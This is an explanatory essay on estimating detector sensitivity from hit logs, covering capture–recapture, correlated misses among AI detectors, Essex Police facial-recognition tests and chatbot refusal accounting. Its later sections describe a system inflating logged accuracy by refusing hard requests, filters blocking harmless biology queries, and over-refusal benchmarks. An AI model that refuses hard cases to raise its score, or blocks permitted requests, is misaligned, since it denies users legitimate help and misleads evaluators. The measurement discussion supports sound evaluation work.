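A catches 80% of what B finds, while B catches only 60% of what A finds, and 80 divided by 60 gives 1.33 again, even though A found only 40 cases to B's 60. The method needs only the stored inputs of each detector's true hits, so two hits-only logs are enough if each detector had its own live traffic. The hits have to be replayed in both directions, because replaying them in only one is misleading. The two halves can contain different numbers of real cases, but the cases must be similar in kind. If A's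 half had the harder ones, the ratio would be off.

### Estimating how many both missed

To get from a ratio to the sensitivities themselves, the analyst can treat B's true hits as a sample of the real cases. A caught 48 of B's 60, or 80%. If those 60 are typical, A catches 80% of all real cases, and since it caught 80 there must be 100. The two detectors together found 92, so both missed 8, and B's sensitivity is 60%. In general,

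number of real cases = (true hits of A × true hits of B) / true hits they share.

This method is capture–recapture with two detectors, and it is related to the estimate based on one detector's repeat flags. Goldberg and Wittes used it in 1978 to estimate how many breast cancers a screening programme had missed.

The formula works only if the hits have been confirmed as real. Suppose A also raised 100 false alerts and B raised 150, with only 10 in common. Counting every alert as real would give 180 × 210 / 58, or about 650 real cases instead of 100, because false alerts rarely coincide and so make the overlap look small relative to the totals.

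Even with perfect checking, the formula is right only if the detectors are *independent* among real cases, meaning that A is as likely to catch a case that B missed as one that B caught. The usual measure of dependence is the odds ratio, which is the number of real cases both caught times the number both missed, divided by the product of the number only A caught and the number only B caught. It is 1 if the detectors are independent, and a higher value means that they tend to catch and miss the same cases.

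| Odds ratio among real cases | Missed by both | Sensitivity of A | Sensitivity of B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 8 | 80% | 60% | 1.33 |
| 2 | 16 | 74% | 56% | 1.33 |
| 5 | 40 | 61% | 45% | 1.33 |
| 13 | 104 | 41% | 31% | 1.33 |

Every row fits the observed counts of 48, 32 and 12 perfectly. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon (2007) explain that when one cell of a table is missing, researchers can't test independence and can only assume it to fill in the cell.

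A confidence interval accounts for chance variation but not for dependence between the detectors. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) searched 2,000 markets for one kind, using a keyword search and a classifier based on meaning. The two methods flagged 49 and 56 markets, with 30 in common, which gave an estimated total of 91 and an interval from 78 to 104. If the odds ratio between the methods were 5, the total would be about 157, far outside that interval. The paper notes that dependence between the methods pushes the estimate down, and treats the estimate as a diagnostic rather than a count.

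### Why detectors miss the same cases

Some cases are hard for both detectors. Suppose 200 wanted people walk past, half with good watchlist photos and half with bad ones. Detector A recognises 90% of the people with good photos and 20% of the others, while detector B recognises 80% and 10% respectively. Within each half, the two detectors are independent.

| | Good photos | Bad photos | Everyone |
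|---|---|---|---|
| Both caught | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Only A caught | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Only B caught | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Both missed | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Estimate of those both missed | 2 | 72 | 8 |

The formula gives 8 people instead of 74 when applied to everyone together, because nearly everyone B caught had a good photo, and A easily catches people with good photos. It is exactly right when applied separately to the people with good photos and the people with bad ones. A force that records the quality of the photo behind each alert can remove this part of the problem, but the estimate for bad photos depends on only two people whom both detectors caught. If B had missed one of them, the estimate would have risen from 72 to 152. A force also can't split the cases by a difficulty it never recorded.

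Similar origins also make detectors more likely to miss the same cases. Detectors trained on the same data have the same gaps in their training, and a supplier may build several products on one underlying model. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, measured the effect for software that recognises AI-written text. Two of the detectors, an open model and a commercial one called Pangram 4, come from the same developer. On a benchmark of texts known to be AI-written, Pangram 4 missed 36% of the texts that the open model missed but only 4% of those that the open model caught, an odds ratio of about 13.

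The open model caught 72% of the benchmark, so it would miss 280 out of 1,000 AI-written texts. Pangram 4 would also miss about 101 of those 280. An analyst who saw only the hits would have 691 texts that both detectors caught, 29 that only the open model caught and 179 that only Pangram 4 caught. From these counts, the formula would give an estimate of 7 or 8 texts that both missed.

Using a detector that works differently reduced the correlation but did not remove it. Binoculars judges text by how predictable it is to language models and needs no labelled examples. The correlation between its misses and the open model's was 0.27. At the published sensitivities of about 72% each, that implies an odds ratio of about 3.5. Both detectors would then miss about 130 of every 1,000 AI-written texts, but the formula would estimate 37. Visokay and colleagues left Pangram 4 out of their estimate of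 how much of the web is AI-written, and they acknowledge that the remaining correlation makes the estimate too low.

Buying the two detectors from different companies may not be enough either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, especially if the models are accurate or share characteristics. One pair agreed on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although nobody has publicly described a link between them. This measure leaves out how often both models are wrong, so it is only indirect evidence about shared misses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of that correlation must come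 from events that would have surprised any forecaster, but the lower human figures suggest that such events aren't the whole explanation.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) counted how many of 150 known errors AI reviewers found, so its results can test the formula directly. Two reviews by one model found 64 errors between them, while one review by that model and one by another found 85. Using a different model therefore helped, although the gain over two reviews by the second model was small enough to be chance. Of the 85 errors, 35 were found by both reviews and 50 by only one. However those 50 are divided between the two reviews, the capture–recapture estimate of errors missed by both is at most 18, but the actual number was 65.

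Overlap can also be unusually small. *PROBE* (2026) compared bugs that AI coding agents reported with bugs that the software's maintainers had fixed. Only about 7% of the agents' reports matched a fix, but about 85% were valid. By capture–recapture, this would mean that the maintainers had fixed only about one bug in twelve. But agents mostly found subtle logic errors, while people found more bugs that show up when the program runs or only in a particular environment. When two detectors specialise like this, the formula can overestimate the number of misses instead of underestimating it. Checking the agents' hits against the maintainers' record would also have been a mistake, since most of the valid ones would have counted as false alerts.

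The formula divides by zero when the two sets of findings don't overlap. *Context Engineering* (2026), a practitioner's paper, describes one such review, in which ChatGPT reported 12 problems and none appeared in the other set. A common variant adds one to each count, so it still gives an estimate, but the range around that estimate is extremely wide.

### Borrowing the association from false alerts

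The two detectors' false alerts also overlap, and a log with a total count shows nearly all of that pattern. In *A capture–recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests*, Böhning and Patilea (2008) proposed using this pattern, assuming that the two tests have the same association among people who are ill as among people who are not.

In the police example, suppose the detectors screened 10,000 people. Among those not on the watchlist, both detectors flagged 10, A alone flagged 90 and B alone flagged 140. They also flagged 92 people on the watchlist, which leaves 9,668 people whom neither flagged, *x* of them on the watchlist and *y* not. The odds ratio is 48*x* / (32 × 12), or *x* / 8, for people on the watchlist and 10*y* / (90 × 140), or *y* / 1,260, for everyone else. If the two ratios are equal, *y* is 157.5 times *x*. Since *x* and *y* add up to 9,668, both detectors would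 have missed about 61 people on the watchlist, and A's sensitivity would be 80 / 153, or 52%.

But "the same association" can mean several things. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes one version with equal odds ratios and another that compares how often A flags cases that B flagged with how often A flags cases overall. The second gives a very different answer here. Among people not on the watchlist, A flags about 1% overall but 10 of the 150 whom B flagged, which is about six times its overall rate. Among wanted people, A caught 80% of those whom B caught. If that is also about six times A's overall rate among wanted people, A's sensitivity is only about 13%.

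| Assumption | Missed by both | Sensitivity of A | Sensitivity of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent among real cases | 8 | 80% | 60% |
| Same odds ratio in both groups | 61 | 52% | 39% |
| Same relative increase in both groups | 533 | 13% | 10% |

The log can't show which of these assumptions is right. *A two-stage estimation for screening studies using two diagnostic tests* (Li, Chu and Nie, 2015) explains that such assumptions are generally untestable because the models are saturated, meaning that each has as many adjustable quantities as the data have independent counts. Here there are six of each, so every version fits the log exactly.

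The total can still be used to check whether the detectors are independent. If they were independent in both groups, the formula would give 8 wanted people and 1,260 others whom neither flagged, which would bring the total to 1,600 people. The cameras saw 10,000, so independence fails in at least one group. Böhning and Patilea found with a simple test that data from screening studies often contradict independence. Their own estimators did better than older ones on studies in which doctors had checked everyone.

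That is good evidence for medical tests of the kind they studied, but there is little reason to expect the same of AI detectors. In face recognition, a bad photo lowers a wanted person's score on both systems, whereas a false alert that both raise usually involves a stranger who looks like someone on the list. These two effects need not be equally strong, and for the AI-text detectors they weren't. Visokay and colleagues ran the open model and Binoculars on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, when almost no text was AI-written. The two detectors flagged 5,278 pages in common, slightly fewer than the 5,422 expected if they were independent, although their misses on AI-written text clearly overlapped. Assuming that the misses were associated only as much as the false alerts would therefore not have corrected for that overlap.

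A statistician can also start with a belief about the sensitivities and update it with the data. *A two-stage Bayesian method for estimating accuracy and disease prevalence* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2014) does this for two stool tests for bowel cancer. Of 5,727 people, 367 tested positive on at least one test, and doctors found cancer or a large growth in 29 of them. Nobody examined the other 5,360. The estimated sensitivities depended mostly on the starting beliefs. With no prior opinion about either test, one test's sensitivity could be anywhere between 1% and 97%. With an expert's view that the tests caught at least 50% and 60% of cases, the estimates were 60% and 68%. With an assumption of at least 80% for both tests, the estimate was 87% for both.

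### A third source

More data can replace some of these assumptions. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that count infections by linking hospital records to other registers, notes that assessing the dependence between two sources requires a third. The same doctors often supply both the hospital codes and the disease notifications, so, according to the review, the two probably overlap more than independent sources would, which makes the estimates too low.

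Suppose the force adds detector C, which catches 47 wanted people. Among those 47, both A and B caught 25, only A caught 10, only B caught 4 and neither caught 8. All four counts are known for these people, so the force can calculate the odds ratio, which is 25 × 8 / (10 × 4), or 5. If A and B have the same association among the people whom C missed, then all three detectors missed about 38 people and A's sensitivity is about 58%. The force still has to assume something about people whom no detector found, but it now has evidence that the simple formula was wrong. If C is another face recognition product that also does poorly on bad photos, the estimate of 38 missed people is probably still too low.

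A random sample is a better second source than any detector. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) shows that if one of the two sources is a random sample of the whole population, the sources are independent by design, however unrepresentative the other one is. This is because random sampling is as likely to pick a hard case as an easy one. Pairing a detector with a random sample is equivalent to checking its hits and a random sample of its non-hits, and needs as many checks.

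User reports are the easiest second source for platforms to get, but they don't suit capture–recapture, because users and the filter don't see the same cases. Once a filter removes a post, nobody can report it, so the overlap is close to zero whatever the filter's sensitivity. Appeals against wrongful removals have a different problem. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, rejects capture–recapture for combining appeals with a platform's own audits, because an obviously wrong removal is more likely both to fail an audit and to prompt an appeal.

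Agarwal and colleagues instead use reports to set an upper limit on sensitivity. Every post that the platform removed only after a confirmed report is a miss, so sensitivity is at most the number of correct removals divided by the sum of correct removals and confirmed reports. The limit of 80 / 92 for detector A comes from the same reasoning. In their invented example, a platform makes a million removals and confirms 140,000 reports of posts its filter had left up. Even if every removal was correct, sensitivity is at most 87.7%, so the platform has missed a target of 95%.

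The ceiling holds no matter who reports posts or how often, though it is loose if few people do. It can be wrong if posts are miscounted. Some reported posts may have come down because the rules changed or new evidence arrived, and these aren't misses. In the example, though, more than 62% of the confirmed reports would have to be of that kind before the 95% target could be met. The count of removals also has to include every way the platform takes posts down. If it includes one classifier's removals but not those of a separate clean-up team, the ceiling comes out too low and the platform looks worse than it is.

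## Testing with planted cases

Police can measure sensitivity directly by putting volunteers on the watchlist, sending them past a camera and counting the alerts. These volunteers are planted cases, meaning cases whose true status the tester knows in advance. If ten volunteers each walk past ten times and the system raises 85 correct alerts, its sensitivity for those volunteers is 85%. Essex Police's live facial recognition policy defines the "true recognition rate" in the same way, as the share of known passes by listed people that set off an alert.

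The tester needs no data about the public. The system can go on deleting data on everyone it doesn't match, while the tester records which volunteers walked past, when, and whether there was an alert. If the system also records the volunteers' scores, the tester can work out the effect of a lower threshold, which isn't possible from a log of hits.

The result of a test with planted volunteers applies to real wanted people only if they are about as easy to recognise as the volunteers. Two tests of the software that Essex Police uses, both at the force's own threshold, gave sensitivities of 51% and 89%.

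### Actors in Chelmsford

Essex Police uses software from Corsight that scores each likeness from 1 to 100, and the force raises an alert at 55 or above. London's 0.64 isn't comparable because it comes from a different product with its own scale. Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge ran the first test and reported it in *Live Facial Recognition: Accuracy, Watchlists, and Deterrence* (March 2026). They had 188 paid actors of varying age, sex and ethnicity walk past cameras on police vans during a live deployment in Chelmsford. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), the force's own review of the technology's effects on different groups, dates the experiment to February 2025.

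At threshold 55, the system correctly identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that it recognised men more often than women, and Black participants more often than those from other ethnic groups. According to the Cambridge report, the ethnic difference was statistically significant.

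Jennings reports that the software identifies about 10 more Black than White people for every 100 of each who pass the camera. The Daily Perspective's *Algorithm Bias Halts Essex Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026) reports that it was 27% more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnicities. If the 27% is a ratio of the two rates, the software recognised about 60% of Black participants and 48% of the others, which is roughly in line with Jennings.

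There were only six false alerts, four of them involving Black participants, who accounted for 536 of the 2,251 observations, according to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*. If a false alert were equally likely for every observation, at least four of the six would involve Black participants about 3% of the time. The Cambridge report called the pattern suggestive rather than conclusive, which seems right because one participant could have triggered several of the six. Jennings nonetheless lists "no disparity" in incorrect identifications among the study's results.

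### Footage from 2022

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes the second test. The laboratory, Britain's national institute for measurement, replayed video from five police deployments in July and August 2022, four in London and one in Cardiff. The Metropolitan Police had collected the video to test a different company's software.

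The video shows 401 participants, aged 12 to 76, walking among an estimated 132,000 members of the public. The participants came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. Organisers asked each participant to walk past the cameras ten times and scanned a barcode on their badge each time, which gave 3,988 known passes. The watchlist held a custody-style photo of each participant, taken the same day, and about 180,000 real custody photos of other people.

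Because the laboratory recorded every match that scored 35 or more, it could calculate results for a range of thresholds.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate, list of 180,000 | Expected false positive rate, list of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 (used in Essex) | 89.3% | 0.17% | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | under 1 in 100,000 |
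| 63 | 83.1% | none seen | under 1 in 100,000 |

The longer a watchlist is, the more likely a stranger is to resemble someone on it. False alerts therefore rise in proportion to the list's length, while sensitivity hardly changes.

Cambridge had recommended lowering the threshold, but the force has kept it at 55. Paul Taylor, the national Police Chief Scientific Adviser, told the force that lowering it to 51 would identify 1.7% more people, which was not necessarily worth 0.23% more false alarms. The 0.23% applies to the laboratory's list of 180,000 names, whereas Essex lists average about 2,000. With a list that short, the change would add two or three false alerts per 100,000 faces, so the case for 51 looks better than the advice suggests.

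Results at 55 varied much less by sex and ethnicity than in Chelmsford. The laboratory called a difference significant if its p-value, the chance of a difference at least that large if the groups' true rates were equal, was below 0.05.

| Participants | Sensitivity at 55 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Women / men | 88.4% / 90.3% | 0.30 |
| Asian / Black / White | 90.7% / 90.8% / 87.6% | 0.23 |
| Lowest and highest of six groups by sex and ethnicity: White men / Black men | 86.5% / 94.3% | 0.15 (all six groups) |
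| Lowest and highest of four age groups: 12–20 / 30–41 | 86.9% / 92.2% | 0.11 (all four groups) |
| Lowest and highest of five days: Oxford Street, 7 July / Piccadilly Circus, 28 July | 84.2% / 93.3% | 0.001 (all five days) |

Only the variation between days was significant at this threshold. At a threshold of 40, the difference between ethnic groups was also significant, with 97.4% for Black participants and 94.2% for White participants.

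At 55, the gap between Black and White participants was 3.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 7. The difference was not significant, but that doesn't mean the groups were equal, because the interval includes both no gap and one not far short of the 10 points in Chelmsford. The results of the two tests therefore differ less on ethnicity than "significant" and "not significant" suggest.

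### Ten walks by one person

Some faces are harder for the software than others, so if it misses a participant on the first of ten walks, it will probably miss that person on several of the others. Ten walks by one person therefore provide less information than ten walks by ten people.

The laboratory's figures show by how much. If 3,988 different people had each walked past once, the 89.3% would have had a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 0.5 percentage points. The laboratory instead worked out a separate rate for each participant and measured how much those rates varied, which gave 0.9. A standard error of 0.9 is what about 1,200 walks by different people would produce. In symbols,

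effective number of walks = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *n* is the number of walks, *m* the number per person, and ρ the correlation between two walks by the same person, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always have the same result. Here ρ comes out at about 0.27.

If the 401 participants had each made a hundred walks instead of ten, the standard error would have fallen only from 0.9 to about 0.8. Recruiting 4,010 people for one walk each would have reduced it to 0.5, with the same total number of walks as in 2022.

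Chelmsford had about 12 observations per actor. If nearly all were of actors on the watchlist and ρ was the same, the standard error was about 2 points and the 95% confidence interval was 47% to 55%. In the worst case, where the software recognised each actor either every time or never, the interval would be about 44% to 58%. Chance in the choice of actors therefore can't explain the gap between Chelmsford's result and 89%.

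The days have the same problem as the walks. All 706 passes on 7 July were in the same street and the same weather, so extra participants that day would have provided no information about other weather. The laboratory's sensitivity is effectively an average over five days. If we treat those five as a random sample of summer days, the confidence interval widens to roughly 84% to 94%, and the sample still includes no winter days and no streets in Essex.

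### Why the answers differ

The force also had a third figure. Jennings reports that Corsight had told it the software correctly matched 99.8% of people in a 2022 test by the US Department of Homeland Security. Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* argues that such near-perfect scores don't reflect how the technology performs in real settings. But the other two tests both took place on real streets, so the gap between their results needs a more specific explanation.

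Light is an obvious possible explanation for the difference in results. Every test day in 2022 was bright and sunny, while the Chelmsford test took place in February. On Oxford Street alone, the result rose from 84% to 91% within a week, though with different participants.

The cameras also differed. The 2022 footage came from two cameras that together covered the whole width of the walking route, while Essex used its own vans. Corsight has since added controls for managing the settings of separate groups of cameras, for example after a lens change.

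The 2022 watchlist photos were nearly ideal. They were full face, evenly lit, without glasses and only hours old. Real watchlists contain worse photos. Jennings mentions custody photos several years old, a thumbnail that someone uploaded instead of the original, and a side view of a missing child.

People may also have behaved differently. Organisers told the 2022 participants to walk normally but not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. The Cambridge researchers set out to study the effect of covering part of the face, so some of their actors presumably had partly hidden faces. The laboratory acknowledged that some people in a real crowd avoid showing their faces, and it focused on the faces the system could process.

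Lastly, the two may not have tested the same version of the software, since Corsight has worked on the algorithm in response to the Cambridge findings. Replaying old footage lets testers compare two companies' products on exactly the same crowd, but it can't test the cameras a particular force has bought.

Nobody has worked out how much each of these contributed. In November, the county's Data Ethics Committee (2025), which advises the force, suggested getting Cambridge and the laboratory together to explain the difference. Essex Police wrote in its public summary, *Live Facial Recognition*, that both studies showed the software performing "at a high level", but gave neither the 51% nor the 89%.

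After a false alert in Southend in October 2024, the force reran the day's CCTV footage against the same watchlist of real wanted people, with the threshold at 40. The original deployment had produced four correct alerts and one false one. The replay produced those five and four more, and reviewers thought the four extra people looked like the ones on the list, though they weren't certain. If they were right, the original deployment had caught four of at least eight wanted people, or at most 50%.

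That is close to the Cambridge result, but eight people is a very small sample, and a threshold of 40 falsely matches many more strangers. At the laboratory's false positive rate for that threshold, a crowd of 39,401 and a list of 1,322 would produce about eight false alerts, so some or all of the four may have been lookalikes.

### From a test to the log

Essex Police stopped its deployments in August 2025, after three false alerts in nine days and the Cambridge findings, and started again in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*, which relays a company announcement, reports 353,000 faces, 173 alerts, 143 interventions, 57 arrests and no false matches in the first 22 deployments since then. The force's own list of 16 deployments up to mid-June is similar, except that one row has an "incorrect intervention" but zero incorrect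 alerts, which may be a typing error.

This log alone is consistent with any miss rate from 0 to 99.95%. If a planted test measures the system's sensitivity, dividing the number of correct alerts by that sensitivity gives an estimate of how many listed people passed by.

| Sensitivity from | Value | Listed people who passed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, best day | 93.3% | 185 | 12 |
| Laboratory, all days | 89.3% | 194 | 21 |
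| Laboratory, worst day | 84.2% | 205 | 32 |
| Cambridge | 50.7% | 341 | 168 |

These numbers are an illustration, since Corsight updated the software during the pause. It changed the algorithm, and the system now waits until a live face is 60 pixels across, up from 50, before trying to recognise it. (It also rejects more low-quality watchlist photos.)

The log can check one part of the laboratory's test. At one false alert per 57,000 faces, 353,000 faces should have produced about six, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in 500. The update doesn't explain this, because the old version did better than predicted too. Before the pause, by Jennings's count, the force had four false alerts in 2,586,230 faces, where the laboratory's rate predicts about 45. (The force's website gives 108,000 faces for the same 76 deployments, which can't be right, since one day in Southend had 39,401.)

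The laboratory's false positive rate was very uncertain because it came from seven false alerts involving only three participants, two Black and one Asian. Crowds in Essex also probably had a smaller share of Black and Asian people than the test did. The log shows that the false positive rate from this careful test was off by a factor of about ten when applied to Essex. A similar error in the sensitivity estimate would not be detectable from the number of alerts.

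The alert scores might reveal whether wanted people are harder to recognise than the test participants. In the laboratory's test, 83.1% of passes scored at least 63 and 89.3% scored at least 55, so 93% of the correct alerts scored 63 or above. If wanted people in Essex are as easy to recognise as the 2022 participants, about 161 of the 173 alerts should have scored that high. If only 120 did, the participants were too easy to recognise and the true sensitivity is probably well below 89%. The force could make this comparison with its own records, though it would need a fresh test of the updated software. A good match would be weaker evidence than a mismatch, because people who never gave the camera a clear view of their faces affect the sensitivity but not the alert scores.

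### X-ray images and test prompts

Airports use planted cases to test the security officers who check X-ray images of bags. These officers almost never see a real bomb, so nobody can judge them by the bombs they find. Many scanners therefore occasionally insert a picture of a gun, knife or explosive into the image of a passenger's bag. If the officer stops the bag, a message explains that the threat was not real. Otherwise, the system records a miss. After some months, the results give a detection rate for each officer.

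The planted images also affect the performance they measure. People tend to overlook things they rarely see, so an officer who sees a fictional threat several times a shift will probably be more alert than one who never does. This helps as long as the airport keeps inserting the images, but the measured rate wouldn't hold if the airport stopped. Officers can also learn to recognise the pictures in the library.

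To test a classifier that screens requests to a chatbot, a developer can plant prompts asking for help with, say, fraud or weapons and count how many it blocks, without reading any customer's messages. Prompts are easy to produce in bulk, so these tests can look far larger than they are. If 5,000 prompts are 100 rewordings each of 50 requests, and rewordings are as alike as two walks by one person in the 2022 footage, they carry about as much information as 180 unrelated requests. Published prompts can also end up in a classifier's training data, which raises its score without improving its performance on requests it hasn't seen.

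### Failures nobody thought of

The main objection to planted cases is that testers can plant only the kinds of failure that somebody has thought of. The 2022 test had no ten-year-old photos, and no participant saw the police van and crossed the road to avoid it. A fraud filter may score 98% on its developer's prompts and still miss a trick that fraudsters invented last month. Adding more cases of the same kinds would make the 98% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't test whether the filter catches the new trick.

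Testers can partly solve this problem by taking the mix of cases from existing records. A police force, for example, can check how many of the photos on its watchlist are old, small or taken from the side. It can then use photos of each sort for its volunteers and weight the results to match the list. If the software recognised 90% of volunteers with good photos and 40% of those with poor ones, and half the list had poor photos, the estimated recognition rate would be 65%. This still assumes that the listed people who walk past have the same mix of photos as the whole list.

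Testers can also collect real misses. The four possible ones in Southend would make good test cases if the force could confirm them, and random checks of real traffic find kinds of miss that nobody predicted. One example in 10,000 checks is too few to estimate how common a kind of miss is, but a tester can plant 200 similar cases and measure fairly precisely how often the system misses them.

A company can also pay outsiders to try to get past its detector, which brings in ideas that the developers didn't have. The outsiders keep trying until something works and most users don't, so their success rate doesn't measure how often the detector misses failures in ordinary traffic. If they fail, that is some evidence that the detector would catch failures nobody has thought of. The evidence is stronger the longer they tried and the more their ideas differed from the developers'.

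## Refusals and cases the system never processed

Some people who pass a police camera look down, wear a scarf or walk behind someone taller, so the software never gives them a score. Chatbots similarly refuse some requests. A log of completed answers leaves these refusals out, so it can overstate accuracy by almost the entire refusal rate.

### Four ways to get no answer

The model may decline, replying, for example, "I can't help with that". A separate filter may block the request before the model sees it. The system may be unable to process the input, for example because it finds no face in a camera image. The system may also abstain because it is unsure, as when a chatbot replies "I don't know".

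Any of these can be a correct decision or a failure. The cell of the two-by-two table depends on the truth about the case.

| Outcome | What counts as a real case | Cell if the case is real | Cell if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model declines | A request it should not help with | True hit | False alert |
| A filter blocks the request | A request it should not let through | True hit | False alert |
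| The software finds no face | A person on the watchlist | Miss | Correct non-hit |
| The system abstains | A question it would have got wrong | True hit | False alert |

A provider that logs only completed answers keeps the cases its filter didn't flag and discards the hits, the reverse of the police log. Checking those answers could show the provider how many harmful requests got through, but not how many harmless ones the filter blocked.

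Refusals also leave different traces. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, describes three. When a filter intervenes, the developer's program receives a successful response marked as a refusal. Input that fails a validation check produces an error code. When the model itself declines, the refusal is plain text, like any other answer. A developer who watches only the error rate would miss all of the filter's blocks.

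### What 95% accuracy can hide

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 requests, refuses 100, and answers the other 900, 855 of them correctly. The log of completed answers shows 95% accuracy. Counting all 1,000 requests, the chatbot handled 85.5% properly if it should have answered the ones it refused, and 95.5% if it was right to refuse them.

If *p* is the logged accuracy and *q* is the share of requests that the system refused, accuracy over all requests lies between *p*(1 − *q*) and *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*. This range is as wide as the refusal rate, and when *p* is high, nearly all of it lies below the logged accuracy. In this example, the logged accuracy can be up to half a point too low or up to 9.5 points too high. If the provider doesn't know how many requests the system refused, the lower limit falls to almost zero, because the 855 correct answers could have come from a million requests.

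A system can raise its logged accuracy by refusing hard cases. Suppose all of the 1,000 requests deserve an answer, and the system gets 98% of the 800 easy ones and half of the 200 hard ones right.

| Policy | Answers | Correct answers | Logged accuracy | Correct answers as a share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 884 | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Refuse half of the hard requests | 900 | 834 | 92.7% | 83.4% |
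| Refuse all the hard requests | 800 | 784 | 98.0% | 78.4% |

The last policy loses 100 correct answers and avoids 100 wrong ones, which may be worthwhile if the questions are about drug doses. Developers face this choice. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often on factual questions than its predecessor and gives more correct and more incorrect answers, with about the same net score.

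Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, also shows how much the treatment of refusals can change a score. Anthropic put biology and cybersecurity filters around the model. When a filter fires, the service can pass the request to a less capable Claude model (fallback). Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a page of test results, reports that fallback occurred on 195 of the 262 tasks in the SRE Bench benchmark. The score was 22.9% with fallback and 10.7% if every task where it occurred counts as a failure.

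Those percentages correspond to 60 and 28 solved tasks. Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone, or 42%. A log of only those 67 tasks would show a score almost four times as high as the 10.7% a customer without fallback would get, which counts blocked tasks as failures. Based on these results, Fable 5.1 could have scored anywhere from 10.7% to 85% with no filter, depending on how many of the 195 blocked tasks it solved.

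Even a log of every answer can mislead when a system falls back to another model, because it includes answers to requests that the main model never handled. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a newsletter article on the earlier Claude Fable 5, reports that Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

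### Faces and photographs the software leaves out

Biometric Update describes the 353,000 faces that Essex Police has scanned since April 2026 as "attempted matches". This suggests that a face is counted only after the software has found it and tried to compare it with the watchlist, though the published figures don't explain how faces are counted. If so, the count omits anyone whose face never reaches the software's current minimum of 60 pixels. The police log would then be truncated for these people but still censored for other non-hits.

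Failing to find a usable face for some passers-by would hardly affect the false positive rate but could greatly reduce sensitivity. If the software recognises 90% of the wanted people whose faces it processes, but finds no usable face for a fifth of the wanted people who walk past, it catches 72% of them. The force could estimate the share of people missed by having someone count passers-by for a few short periods. If that person counted 500 people and the software counted 430 faces, the software missed about 14% of people, assuming it counted nobody twice.

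The software can also reject a photograph before it reaches the watchlist. Essex Police told the Data Ethics Committee in November 2025 that poor-quality images were the main cause of its false alerts. The force had asked its supplier to fix this, and the system now rejects images with too few pixels. Computer Weekly, a trade magazine, had earlier reported that the force traced the only false alert in 1.7 million faces to a low-quality watchlist photo.

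The rule protects strangers from mistaken stops, but a wanted person whose only photo is poor can no longer set off an alert. If 30 wanted people walk past and 10 of them have only poor photos, those 10 cannot set off an alert.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| People with good photos whom the system caught | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| People with poor photos whom the system caught | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
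| False alerts | 2 | 0 |
| Precision | 91% | 100% |
| Sensitivity among people on the searchable watchlist | 70% | 90% |
| Sensitivity among everyone the police want | 70% | 60% |

The system finds three fewer people, but its precision rises, and so does its sensitivity as testers normally measure it. The 10 people with poor photos are no longer on the list the software searches, so they count as strangers it correctly ignored.

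It is too early to tell from the log whether the rule has reduced false alerts in Essex. Before the pause in deployments, the force had four false alerts in about 2.6 million faces. At that rate, there would be a 58% chance of none in the 353,000 faces since, even without the rule.

The committee's minutes don't include the number of rejected photos. A count of rejected photos, and of those that staff later replaced with better pictures, would show how many people the rule leaves unsearchable, but not who they are. Essex Police does not normally collect demographic data on its watchlists (Essex Police, 2026), so it couldn't routinely tell whether the rejected photos came mostly from one group.

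### Harmless requests that chatbots refuse

Researchers measure wrongful refusal with planted cases, which are prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Every refusal of such a prompt is a false alert. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes two widely used sets, XSTest, with 250 handwritten prompts, and OR-Bench, with 80,000. Models tested on XSTest often reacted to individual words. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) added conversations of several turns. It reports that four Llama models answered more of the safe prompts when they were told to ignore the trigger word or when the prompt was rephrased.

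A model can refuse very few harmless prompts while its filter blocks many. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects in seven languages and found that it refused none when developers used it directly and 0.34% on the company's own website. But those tests left out the filters that are used with the model in practice. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the earlier Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that many would be harmless. In August it retrained the filter, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing.

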